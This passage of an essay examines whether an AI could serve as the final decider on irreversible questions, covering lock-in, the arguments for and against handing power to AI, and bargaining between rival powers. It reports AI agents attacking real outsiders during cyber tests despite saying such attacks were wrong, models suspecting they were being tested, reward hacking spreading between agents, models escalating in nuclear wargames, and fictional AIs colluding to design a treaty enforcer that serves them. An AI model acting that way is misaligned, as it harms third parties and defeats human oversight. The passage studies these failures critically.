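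These proposals leave a president free to act alone on a warning of attack, and the warning may be false. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded into American warning computers made it look as if a large Soviet attack was under way. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one. Requiring a second person's consent would add little if both people saw the same false data and had the same ten minutes to decide. It would help more to stop relying on missiles that the president must launch quickly or lose.

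None of these proposals appears to have become law, and as of 2026 the president still holds the authority alone. A decider on space settlement or aerosols would seldom face a ten-minute deadline, so the people who delegate to it would have much less reason to give up the requirement of a second party's consent.

### When one failure lasts

Death ended the rule of the leaders Jones and Olken studied, but an AI decider need not die. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs that lasts for a very long time and resists correction. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any fixed set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It leaves open whether anyone would choose to do this.

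The argument covers the usual ways institutions decay. People misremember their founders' intentions, but a computer can store a detailed set of values, or an entire AI mind, with error correction that makes accidental changes extremely unlikely. A fire or a war can destroy an archive, but copies in many places would survive anything short of a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort to destroy them all. Staff bring their own ambitions, but AI systems could replace them if researchers learn to reliably give those systems the intended aims, which they can't yet do.

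AI systems might still change their values as they learn. To prevent this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, or ask many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follow the majority. At the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, including progress in philosophy. If the decider was appointed to protect a long reflection, such a ban could end that reflection.

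External threats are the last source of change. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could monitor everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. A decider that had to stop every forbidden launch would need much the same powers.

Backup copies protect the decider from breakdowns and ensure that no single accident can destroy it, but they also preserve any flaw it had from the start. If the original has a hidden loyalty, every copy has it too. Restarting the original system would bring the loyalty back, and a majority vote among the copies wouldn't correct it because they all share it.

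*AGI and Lock-in* also describes an institution that is stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. Principals could reserve that power for themselves to correct a mistake found a century later. Anyone who wanted to capture the decider would then try to capture the principals.

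## An AI system as the decider

Bentham's Bulldog makes the fullest recent case for giving AI systems the final say, arguing that they could surpass people in virtue, competence and speed. Evolution shaped human character without regard to morality, whereas developers can try to make an AI honest and compassionate. A more capable mind could also work out how to divide space without wasting most of it on competition. If technology advances fast enough, some decisions may have to be made before anyone could think them through.

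Bentham's Bulldog envisions an AI that would keep examining moral arguments and change its aims when it found good reason to. An AI that preserved today's values would also preserve today's mistakes, which could make the future much less valuable. For example, some philosophers hold that the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare, and others that an extra life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. A future that was ideal on the threshold view might achieve about 1 per cent of the value possible on the sum view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody steered would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise world.

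These guesses also raise the cost of handing over to the wrong AI. One that settled on a mistaken theory and applied it everywhere would lose as much as people would, and probably more thoroughly. Bentham's Bulldog therefore sets six conditions for handoff:

- *Alignment*: strong evidence that the AI has no concealed aims, either from good behaviour when it had real chances to misbehave or from inspection of its internal workings.
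- *Philosophical aptitude*: an interest in finding moral truth, at a level that professional philosophers might rate above the best humans.
- *No lock-in*: a willingness to go on revising its values.
- *Coherence*: stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current systems lack.
- *Intelligence*: enough for the decision in question, and vast superiority to people before it takes over most decisions.
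- *A record on lesser decisions*, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the largest decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

It is hard to check whether an AI meets both the lock-in and coherence conditions, because it must change its values for good reasons and otherwise keep them. Somebody has to distinguish moral progress from drift, and people who could do that reliably would have less need of the AI. Bentham's Bulldog also proposes making an early handoff reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention, but that process could not undo a launch the AI had already approved.

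### Who would lose their say

One objection to handoff is that it would take the largest decisions away from nearly everyone alive. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, and that people who stayed in charge might give those minds no say. On this view, giving AIs political rights would be one of the better ways to hand off, because they would eventually be numerous enough to hold most of the power. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that taking part in decisions matters much apart from the quality of the results, since children can't vote and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a vote on which treatments to develop.

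However, unlike patients, who decide whether to take the treatment, the principals would have no choice about how the AI divided the galaxy. Giving digital minds votes would also create a new way to capture the decision, because a company that could copy minds cheaply could make enough of them to form a majority.

A third, more persuasive reply is that humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while the AI used the rest of space for whatever is morally best. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth than about distant galaxies, so this deal might give both sides most of what they want. But it might not last if the AI's idea of the best use of space horrified people.

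### Overruling a chess champion

Many people would prefer to let an AI propose decisions and a human veto them. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. If the AI judges better than the human, it will be right in most of their disagreements, and the veto will make things worse.

Chess, though, has an agreed measure of success, and Carlsen's rating rests on a long record of undisputed results, so a beginner who disagrees with him has excellent reason to defer. Nobody has a record of dividing galaxies, and people disagree about what dividing them well would mean. Carlsen and the beginner also both want to win, while one purpose of a veto is to guard against an AI whose goals differ from its principals'. Finally, a chess player has to move, so a beginner who rejects Carlsen's best move must play a worse one, whereas principals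 who reject a launch can usually wait and ask again.

Suppose an AI wrongly approves 1.3 per cent of harmful projects and wrongly refuses 1.3 per cent of good ones, as the decider who averaged five estimates did, and a human who is wrong 16 per cent of the time can veto its approvals. If their errors are independent, the veto cuts the share of harmful projects launched from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent but raises the share of good projects refused from 1.3 to 17 per cent. With good and harmful projects equally common, the veto is worth having if a wrongful launch is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the AI has a hidden flaw that makes it approve everything, that threshold falls to about three times, which is low for a decision that nobody can undo.

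A judge much weaker than the AI can still be a useful check on it, provided the judgement is independent. A president who reads only the AI's briefings cannot judge it independently.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a veto would block the AI's most valuable advice. People have already made the moral changes they found easy, so the errors left for an AI to correct will be the ones they least want to correct. Wild animal suffering may be an example, since most people have never considered it. This argument is plausible if the AI is right. But an AI that had gone wrong would also recommend things people disliked, and people could not tell from their dislike alone which kind of AI they had.

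### Judgement that nobody can check

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, considers a more limited handover. The AIs would do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other serious risks and make the strategic decisions. Humans would still decide long-run questions of value, including how to govern Earth and what to do with space, and could correct or shut down the AIs. Greenblatt thinks even this would be a huge risk if rushed, and would much rather buy time.

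Greenblatt also disagrees with Bentham's Bulldog about how capable the AI should be. He would defer to systems only a little above the minimum needed for the job, roughly at the level of top human experts, because smarter ones are harder to align and oversee. Systems at that level might still work more than thirty times as fast as people.

Greenblatt mostly sets aside the danger that the AIs are secretly plotting, but still finds the task difficult. The AIs need good judgement on messy questions where they get little or no feedback and people can't effectively check their answers. He hopes they need not start out perfect, because AIs wise enough to make their successors wiser would improve with each generation. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, he puts the chance of success above 90 per cent. He is fairly confident that such a self-correcting process exists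 but unsure how easy it is to start. It would help with an irreversible decision only if the AIs improved before making that decision.

A long record of good work doesn't settle whether an AI has this kind of judgement, because training can produce two different systems with the same record. One tries to find the right answer, and the other has learned to give whatever answer its human graders will accept. Both give the same answers when the graders can check them, so principals who begin by thinking each system equally likely should still think so after a thousand perfect scores. The systems give different answers only on questions the graders can't check, and those include the ones the principals want to delegate.

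Running a company is a lesser decision whose results can be checked, since the owners can see whether the company makes money. A survey of philosophers would measure how well the AI's arguments convince them, but an AI could be convincing and wrong.

Better tests would target the point where the two systems start to differ. Greenblatt suggests weakening the supervision during training and then grading the result with stronger supervision. For instance, graders might spend an hour on each answer during training, and experts might then spend a month on a sample. If the AI does much worse under closer examination, it has probably learned to satisfy the graders, and the principals should expect it to do even worse on questions the experts can't judge.

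Developers could also test an AI on a subject that people have already explored, such as string theory. They would keep the field's results out of the AI's training data and see whether it made sensible progress from an early starting point. Unpublished research on AI safety could serve the same purpose.

Greenblatt expects such tests to give useful signals but not a high degree of assurance, and thinks they would be "a huge mess" if people had only a few months. Ethics may be the hardest subject to test. A month of checking can expose a mistake in physics that an hour of checking missed, but Greenblatt notes that extra effort in philosophy doesn't reliably produce an accurate answer. Without a better answer for comparison, the principals can't measure how far the AI's answer falls short.

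### How current models behave

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether AI systems could solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs an AI agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the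 attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation to find out why it happened. They edited the model's working notes, adding more and more evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it continue. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. But when allowed to continue, it still attacked in every sample, even with sixteen additions. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

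Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they answered that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and did so more often than the other models. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured finishing the task, although they had little information about the training.

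Principals choosing a decider would naturally want to interview the candidates. Mythos 5 would have done well in the interview.

The investigators then put eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
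| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that avoids attacking for practical reasons may attack once it becomes more capable. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of runs its output described the results it was shown as fabricated.

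The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better aims or are better at spotting a test. The first of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions relies on good behaviour when the AI could have misbehaved, which is much weaker evidence if the AI suspects that the opportunity is a test.

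Other evidence is more favourable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The search found the four serious incidents the company already knew of, in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, looked for sabotage of safety research by four leading models and confirmed none. Serious misconduct therefore seems rare in the work these systems have done so far. But a decider would face unusual, high-stakes cases, and a low average rate is weak evidence of how it would act in them.

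### Models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models on decisions closer to those the decider would face. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

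Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. Over more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three quarters of the games. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, principals who had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it acts when there is one.

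A decider acting for all parties would not be playing to win, so these rates don't predict how it would rule. Claude's behavior in one game is more relevant. It remarked that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, and it escalated sharply on the same turn. As in the AISI experiments, a model that could state the relevant consideration did not always act on it.

### Acting only when several AIs agree

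Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could hand over power on condition that the leading AIs from several developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all agree on the plan, while outside investigators watch for collusion. This safeguard doesn't require complete trust in any one system, because a single company's model with a hidden loyalty couldn't push a decision through alone.

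Almost all the protection from using three AIs instead of one depends on their errors being independent. If each wrongly approves 5 per cent of harmful projects and their errors are independent, all three will approve the same one about once in 8,000 cases. If instead a shared flaw makes all three approve one harmful project in 100, they will fail together about 80 times as often, even though each still errs 5 per cent of the time.

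Models from different companies share some failings. UK AISI found that every model in one analysis tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests some of the time. In the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outsiders. But the rates ranged from zero to 60 per cent, which suggests that training makes a difference and that a varied panel is better than three copies of one model.

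AIs that are independent at first may stop being so once they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. They could honestly fail that test, report it, or cheat by breaking an explicit rule to pass it. In one experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. On teams, 94 per cent cheated when they could see that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4 per cent when they saw only honest work.

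Cheats still influenced other agents after being rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall rate to 12 per cent after three rounds. Without them, it would have reached 30 per cent.

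The experiments used coding tasks, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and the agents in each network all ran on the same model. So the results don't show that AIs from rival companies would copy one another's moral errors, but they add to the case for collecting each panel member's ruling before it sees the others'. Past rulings also need careful handling, because later judges learn from an accepted ruling what they can get away with. In one experiment, when Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent.

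The results for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, give some support to the idea of a panel. It never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat succeed. If a plan needs unanimous approval, one member like that can stop it. The principals would need to know in advance which model that was, or include enough different models that at least one was likely to behave this way.

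### Where people accept an AI's ruling

People have begun to accept AI rulings in small commercial disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft before issuing the award. The AI's role is therefore formally advisory, and whether it decides cases in practice depends on how often the reviewer changes the result.

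In contract disputes, the parties consent, established contract law sets the standard for a good ruling, and the loser pays a sum of money. Irreversible decisions lack these features, so the acceptance of an AI's rulings in contract disputes is weak evidence that twenty nations would accept its ruling on the climate.

Public attitudes vary with the question and the country. In a 2021 survey by Spain's IE University, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of British respondents were opposed. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) found that people resisted machines making moral choices in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the choices turned out well. They objected less if the machine only gave advice.

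Both studies predate current AI systems, and opinion may have shifted now that more than a billion people use AI. But if people still prefer AI to advise rather than decide, principals may insist on a human veto whether or not it improves the decisions.

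## Whether rival powers could agree on one decider

Rival post-AGI powers have no court above them to enforce a decider's rulings, and the side ruled against might lose nearly everything. They would accept one decider only if each expected to gain from it, they could agree on what it should pursue, and each trusted the other to obey rulings it disliked.

### What each side stands to gain

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives an example in which both sides gain a lot from a deal. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will win a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so r units are worth log₁₀ r to them. Winning is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so a power with probability p of winning values the race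 at 4p, the same as a guaranteed 10^(4p) units.

At even odds, the race is worth only 100 units to each side, while a deal that guarantees each side half of the total gives it 5,000. Both powers prefer an even split to the race if each has between about an 8 and 92 per cent chance of winning. Outside that range, the stronger power wants more than half. With a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would want at least 91 per cent of the total.

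| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus left to bargain over shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, so waiting reduces it on average. Suppose the stronger side has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, and news over the next year is equally likely to move that to 70 or 90 per cent. The surplus would then average about 7,700 units next year, compared with 8,400 now. The stronger side may still want to hold out, but the weaker side can offer it a larger share for signing early and still benefit.

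The result depends heavily on the logarithm. A government might instead value every unit equally, perhaps because it wanted to fill as many galaxies as possible with its own kind of society. It would then value the even gamble at about 5,000 units, and its only gain from a guaranteed 5,000 would be avoiding the damage of a conflict.

The two powers must also roughly agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and no division of 10,000 units can satisfy both. Over-optimism can therefore stop the powers from appointing a common decider, even though it is also what makes one useful.

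### Living with the rulings

Each side in this example knows what it will get, whereas a decider could rule in ways neither side can predict. Some uncertainty about the ruling does little harm. If a power is equally likely to receive 10 or 90 per cent of the total, that chance is worth 3,000 units to it, which is still thirty times the value of the even gamble.

Even a small risk of losing almost everything can be reason to refuse a shared decider, especially for the stronger side, which can also refuse most easily. Suppose the decider will divide the resources evenly unless one power's rival has captured it, in which case that power gets 1 unit. If the power has even odds of winning the race, it should accept the decider as long as the chance of capture is below 46 per cent. That limit falls to about 13 per cent for a power with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and to 3 per cent for one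 with a 90 per cent chance.

The mandate could help by guaranteeing each side a minimum share. If that minimum were 10 per cent of the total, even the worst possible ruling would be better for both powers than the race, provided their chances of winning the race were between 25 and 75 per cent. A minimum share works for territory or energy, which the parties can divide, but not for a decision such as whether to release a self-spreading organism. On questions like that, a mandate could at most promise the losing side compensation.

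Rivals would find it even harder to accept one of their own as the decider. In September 2017 the founders of OpenAI were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, writing for Greg Brockman and himself, told Elon Musk that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one. He argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

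Musk had told his OpenAI co-founders that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote to him that his insistence on control during the negotiations had undermined that assurance. The same message questioned Sam Altman's reasons for wanting to be chief executive. The talks failed, Musk left the board in February 2018, and in 2023 he founded a competing company, xAI. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. These colleagues shared a purpose but could not agree to let one of them make the final decisions. Governments that already regard each other as threats would presumably find it harder.

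### One set of aims for parties who disagree

If the rivals do accept an outsider, they then have to tell it what to maximise. When they agree about the facts and differ only in their values, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the decider should give each party's utility a fixed weight and maximise the weighted sum. Any policy that it can't improve for one party without making another worse off maximises a sum of this kind.

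Rival powers also disagree about the facts, and fixed weights can then work badly for them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one.

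A robot that weights Alice and Bob equally will always cut the cake in half, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth only 30. But Alice and Bob would both prefer a robot that gave Alice the whole cake if it looked red and Bob the whole cake if it looked green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake under that rule, so each expects 27, compared with 20 from the even split. No fixed pair of weights would make the robot follow this rule, whatever it believes about the colour.

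The economists Hylland and Zeckhauser had already found the general problem in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979). They considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose one option when every member prefers another. They proved that the group can meet these conditions only by taking its beliefs from a single member. Economists call this member a dictator, even if the member did not take power by force.

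In 1995 Philippe Mongin reached similar results from Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. According to his summary in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, the milder requirements to respect unanimity make one party a dictator, and the strongest can't be met unless the parties have the same probabilities or the same utilities. These conclusions depend on some technical assumptions, without which there are a few exceptions.

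Vaguer beliefs can help rival powers agree on a decider if each power treats every figure in its range alike. If one puts the chance of a failed monsoon between 50 and 70 per cent, and another between 60 and 80, the decider could work within the overlap. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, finds that overlap is not enough when the parties regard some figures as more plausible than others. They must then share at least one most plausible estimate. If one power's best guess is 64 per cent and the other's is 65, a decider that respects unanimity has to give at least one party's interests no weight. The proof assumes that each party cares about some choice that leaves all the others indifferent, which is easy to believe of rival states.

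This should worry the powers more if they want the decider to honour every unanimous preference. Suppose both want to send out settlement fleets early because each is confident that its own ships will arrive first. A decider that refused would overrule both, but it might be right to, since they agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. Powers that appoint a decider partly to correct their own optimism have good reason to let it overrule them in such cases.

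*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can choose rationally and learn correctly from evidence while respecting a weaker form of unanimity. To do so, it must average its members' values and combine their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying the probabilities, taking a root and rescaling. For two equally weighted forecasts of 80 and 40 per cent, this gives 62 per cent, whereas an ordinary average gives 60.

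### Weights that follow the evidence

The powers will judge a draft mandate by their own beliefs, however, and may refuse to sign if another draft looks better to both of them. Critch therefore keeps the respect for unanimity and gives up the fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, and a 2018 paper by Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, develop the same result. An efficient shared policy uses each party's own beliefs to judge what serves that party. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave to whatever the decider has since observed:

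new weight ∝ starting weight × probability given to what happened

Suppose two powers start with equal weights, and the first puts the chance of a failed monsoon at 0.8 and the second at 0.4. If the monsoon fails, multiplying each power's weight by the probability it gave that outcome gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the new weights are two thirds and one third. If it doesn't fail, the products are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the new weights are one quarter and three quarters.

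The decider acts as if a coin toss at the start had determined which power was right about both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. It therefore treats evidence about rainfall as also being evidence about whose aims to serve. This is odd as moral reasoning, because a government can forecast rain well and still have bad aims. It makes more sense as a bet in which each power gives up influence in the futures it considers unlikely and gains influence in those it expects.

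The theorem also assumes that the powers know each other's beliefs, have heard each other's reasons and still disagree. If one of them has better data, sharing it may be more useful than betting. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee fairness. A policy that serves one power and ignores the other is efficient, because any improvement for the second would make the first worse off. The powers therefore have to bargain over the starting weights, and the result depends on what each could get alone.

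The bets add much less value than the original agreement. If both powers value resources logarithmically, the decider should give each a share equal to its weight. In the example with 10,000 units, the first power would receive 6,667 units if the monsoon failed and 2,500 if it didn't. Judging by its own forecast, the first power would value that prospect at about 5,480 units, and the second would value its side of the bet at about 5,420. Both values are less than 10 per cent above a guaranteed 5,000. However strongly the powers disagreed, a bet could never be worth more than the whole 10,000 units, or twice an even share, whereas the original agreement multiplied the value of each side's prospects by fifty.

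### Losing the bet

Repeated bets can leave one power with very little weight. If the decider observes five events in a row that the first power thought twice as likely as the second did, the weights reach 32 to 1 and the second power keeps about 3 per cent of the total. A power that gave no chance to an event that then happens permanently loses all its weight.

Desai and colleagues simulated a simple case in which a robot crosses a frozen lake for two principals. The first wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move will succeed. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a fifth of the moves will go astray. On a lake where every move succeeded, the robot headed for goal 2 at first, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. On a slippery lake, the first move went astray, and the robot immediately stopped serving the first principal, who had believed this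 was impossible.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how each losing principal would see its prospects as the robot acted. On the reliable lake, the principal who wanted goal 2 remained hopeful until the robot turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. They point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. In the example with 10,000 units, a power whose share had fallen to 3 per cent would have about 300 units, which is still more than it could expect from a race at even odds. But if its chance of winning a race had risen above 62 per cent, it would do better to quit.

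Because the weights depend on what the decider observes, each power also has a motive to interfere with the evidence. A record of a failed monsoon raises the first power's share from 2,500 units to 6,667, so that power could falsify the rain gauges or try to cause the drought. The theorem doesn't cover such interference, since only the shared machine acts in the model. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals go on living in the machine's surroundings, and leave that problem to later work. Critch adds that parties may misstate their beliefs from the start to get better terms.

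The powers could bet only on things that neither can alter, or require several independent measurements. In this example, though, the bets add under 10 per cent to the value of the deal, while creating a motive to tamper and leaving the loser bitter. Rivals in that position would probably do better to fix the weights at the outset, without betting.

### Promises that a stronger power can break

Even a power content with its share has to ask whether the other side will keep the deal. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, some division of the prize should leave both sides better off than fighting. One of his explanations for why states fight anyway is that they can't credibly promise to respect the division later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) emphasises large, rapid shifts in power as the cause.

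Suppose two powers will divide space next year. The whole is worth 100, each unit has equal value, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. This year the first power would win a war half the time, so an attack now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. Its chance of winning will fall to 10 per cent by next year. The second power promises an even split.

Next year, however, the second power could get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so nobody should believe it will settle for 50. The first power could then get at most 20 by bargaining. It therefore attacks now and expects 40, although both sides would have preferred the promised 50. In this model, a weakening power attacks whenever the strength it expects to lose (here 40 points) is greater than what the two sides together would lose by fighting (here 20).

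Appointing a decider doesn't solve this by itself. If the decider ruled next year that the powers must share equally, the second power would have the same reason to ignore the ruling as it had to break its promise. AI could make the problem worse, because a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive one. The usual penalties for breaking treaties, such as sanctions and a bad reputation, would do little to deter a state that expects to dominate everyone who might impose them.

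Forethought's article discusses several ways to make the promise credible. In one, the powers grow in step and answer small violations with small retaliations. Each must be able to see the other's strength, care enough about the future, and be unable to win through any single violation. American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and inspectors to let each side see the other's strength. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation. The method would fail if a power could build the decisive technology in secret.

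A staged deal would cover only the resources the powers can use in the next twenty years or so, after which they would negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, which may have made it easier to sign. But a power that has grown stronger by the renewal will demand better terms, so both sides may race to be the stronger one by then. Staging also helps only if the early stages include no irreversible steps.

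A power could instead bind itself by giving AI systems the authority to damage its own resources if it breaks the deal. In the example, the second power gains 30 units by breaking its promise, so a system certain to destroy more than 30 of that power's units would make that unprofitable. If a broken promise would leave the first power with nothing, it should wait only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the system works. A power could also use AI systems to threaten a rival with retaliation. This would be a more precise version of the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", which was meant to fire nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the leadership. With either kind of system, a false alarm would cause the damage that the threat was meant to prevent.

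The powers could also build an enforcer together, if they could keep either side from capturing it while it was being built. Or they could gradually merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, competition rules and, for many of them, the currency. Those members hoped that depending on one another would make war less likely. Merging makes it hard to leave, and nobody has to trust a hidden device. But it took decades in Europe, and a race to build advanced AI may not allow that long.

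The article reaches no firm conclusion about whether great powers could make a deal, though it is more optimistic than pessimistic. Its proposals can work together. They are most valuable to a declining power if they work before the balance of power shifts, but at that stage nobody has tested them.

### Building the decider together

One reader of the article went further, suggesting that the United States and China jointly build a single "consensus" superintelligence with aims that both regard as good. It would make the decisions and enforce them itself. Another reader replied that if the two governments could cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe.

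The reply is persuasive because a ban requires less of both sides. Each would have to check that the other was not training a forbidden system. With a joint superintelligence, both would have to check that the system had the aims they had agreed on, which nobody yet knows how to do. The case for building one is that a ban has to survive every later shift in power, while a working superintelligence might settle the commitment problem permanently. That permanence would also make a mistake in its aims so dangerous. The two governments could begin with a ban and use the time to learn whether they can agree on aims. Critch and Russell studied shared AI because nations that cannot agree on its aims may rush to build rival systems, with less time to make any of them safe.

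Fictional scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, show how a joint decider could go wrong. In one from 2026, two AI systems with aims of their own, one American and one Chinese, bargain with a third that is loyal to the United States. They agree that the Chinese system will get half of space and the other two a quarter each, and they design another AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. The public knows Consensus-1 only as the enforcer of an arms-control treaty on AI, and nobody outside the top of the American government hears about the division of space.

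Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and suitable chips take nearly a year to manufacture. Until then, governments enforce the treaty crudely, by shutting down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI. Humanity survives and prospers, but permanently loses three quarters of space. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the project's scenario from the year before, a treaty AI with the same name is supposed to serve both countries but serves the two AIs that designed it.

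These stories describe a real weakness, though they are not evidence about what will happen. Governments that relied on their own AI systems to negotiate, design and check a joint decider might not notice if it served those systems. Before signing, they would need people, or other AI systems they had good reason to trust, to examine the design independently.

### The diplomatic position in 2026

Official talks between the United States and China are nowhere near agreement on a single decider. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva, but the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover best practices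 for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

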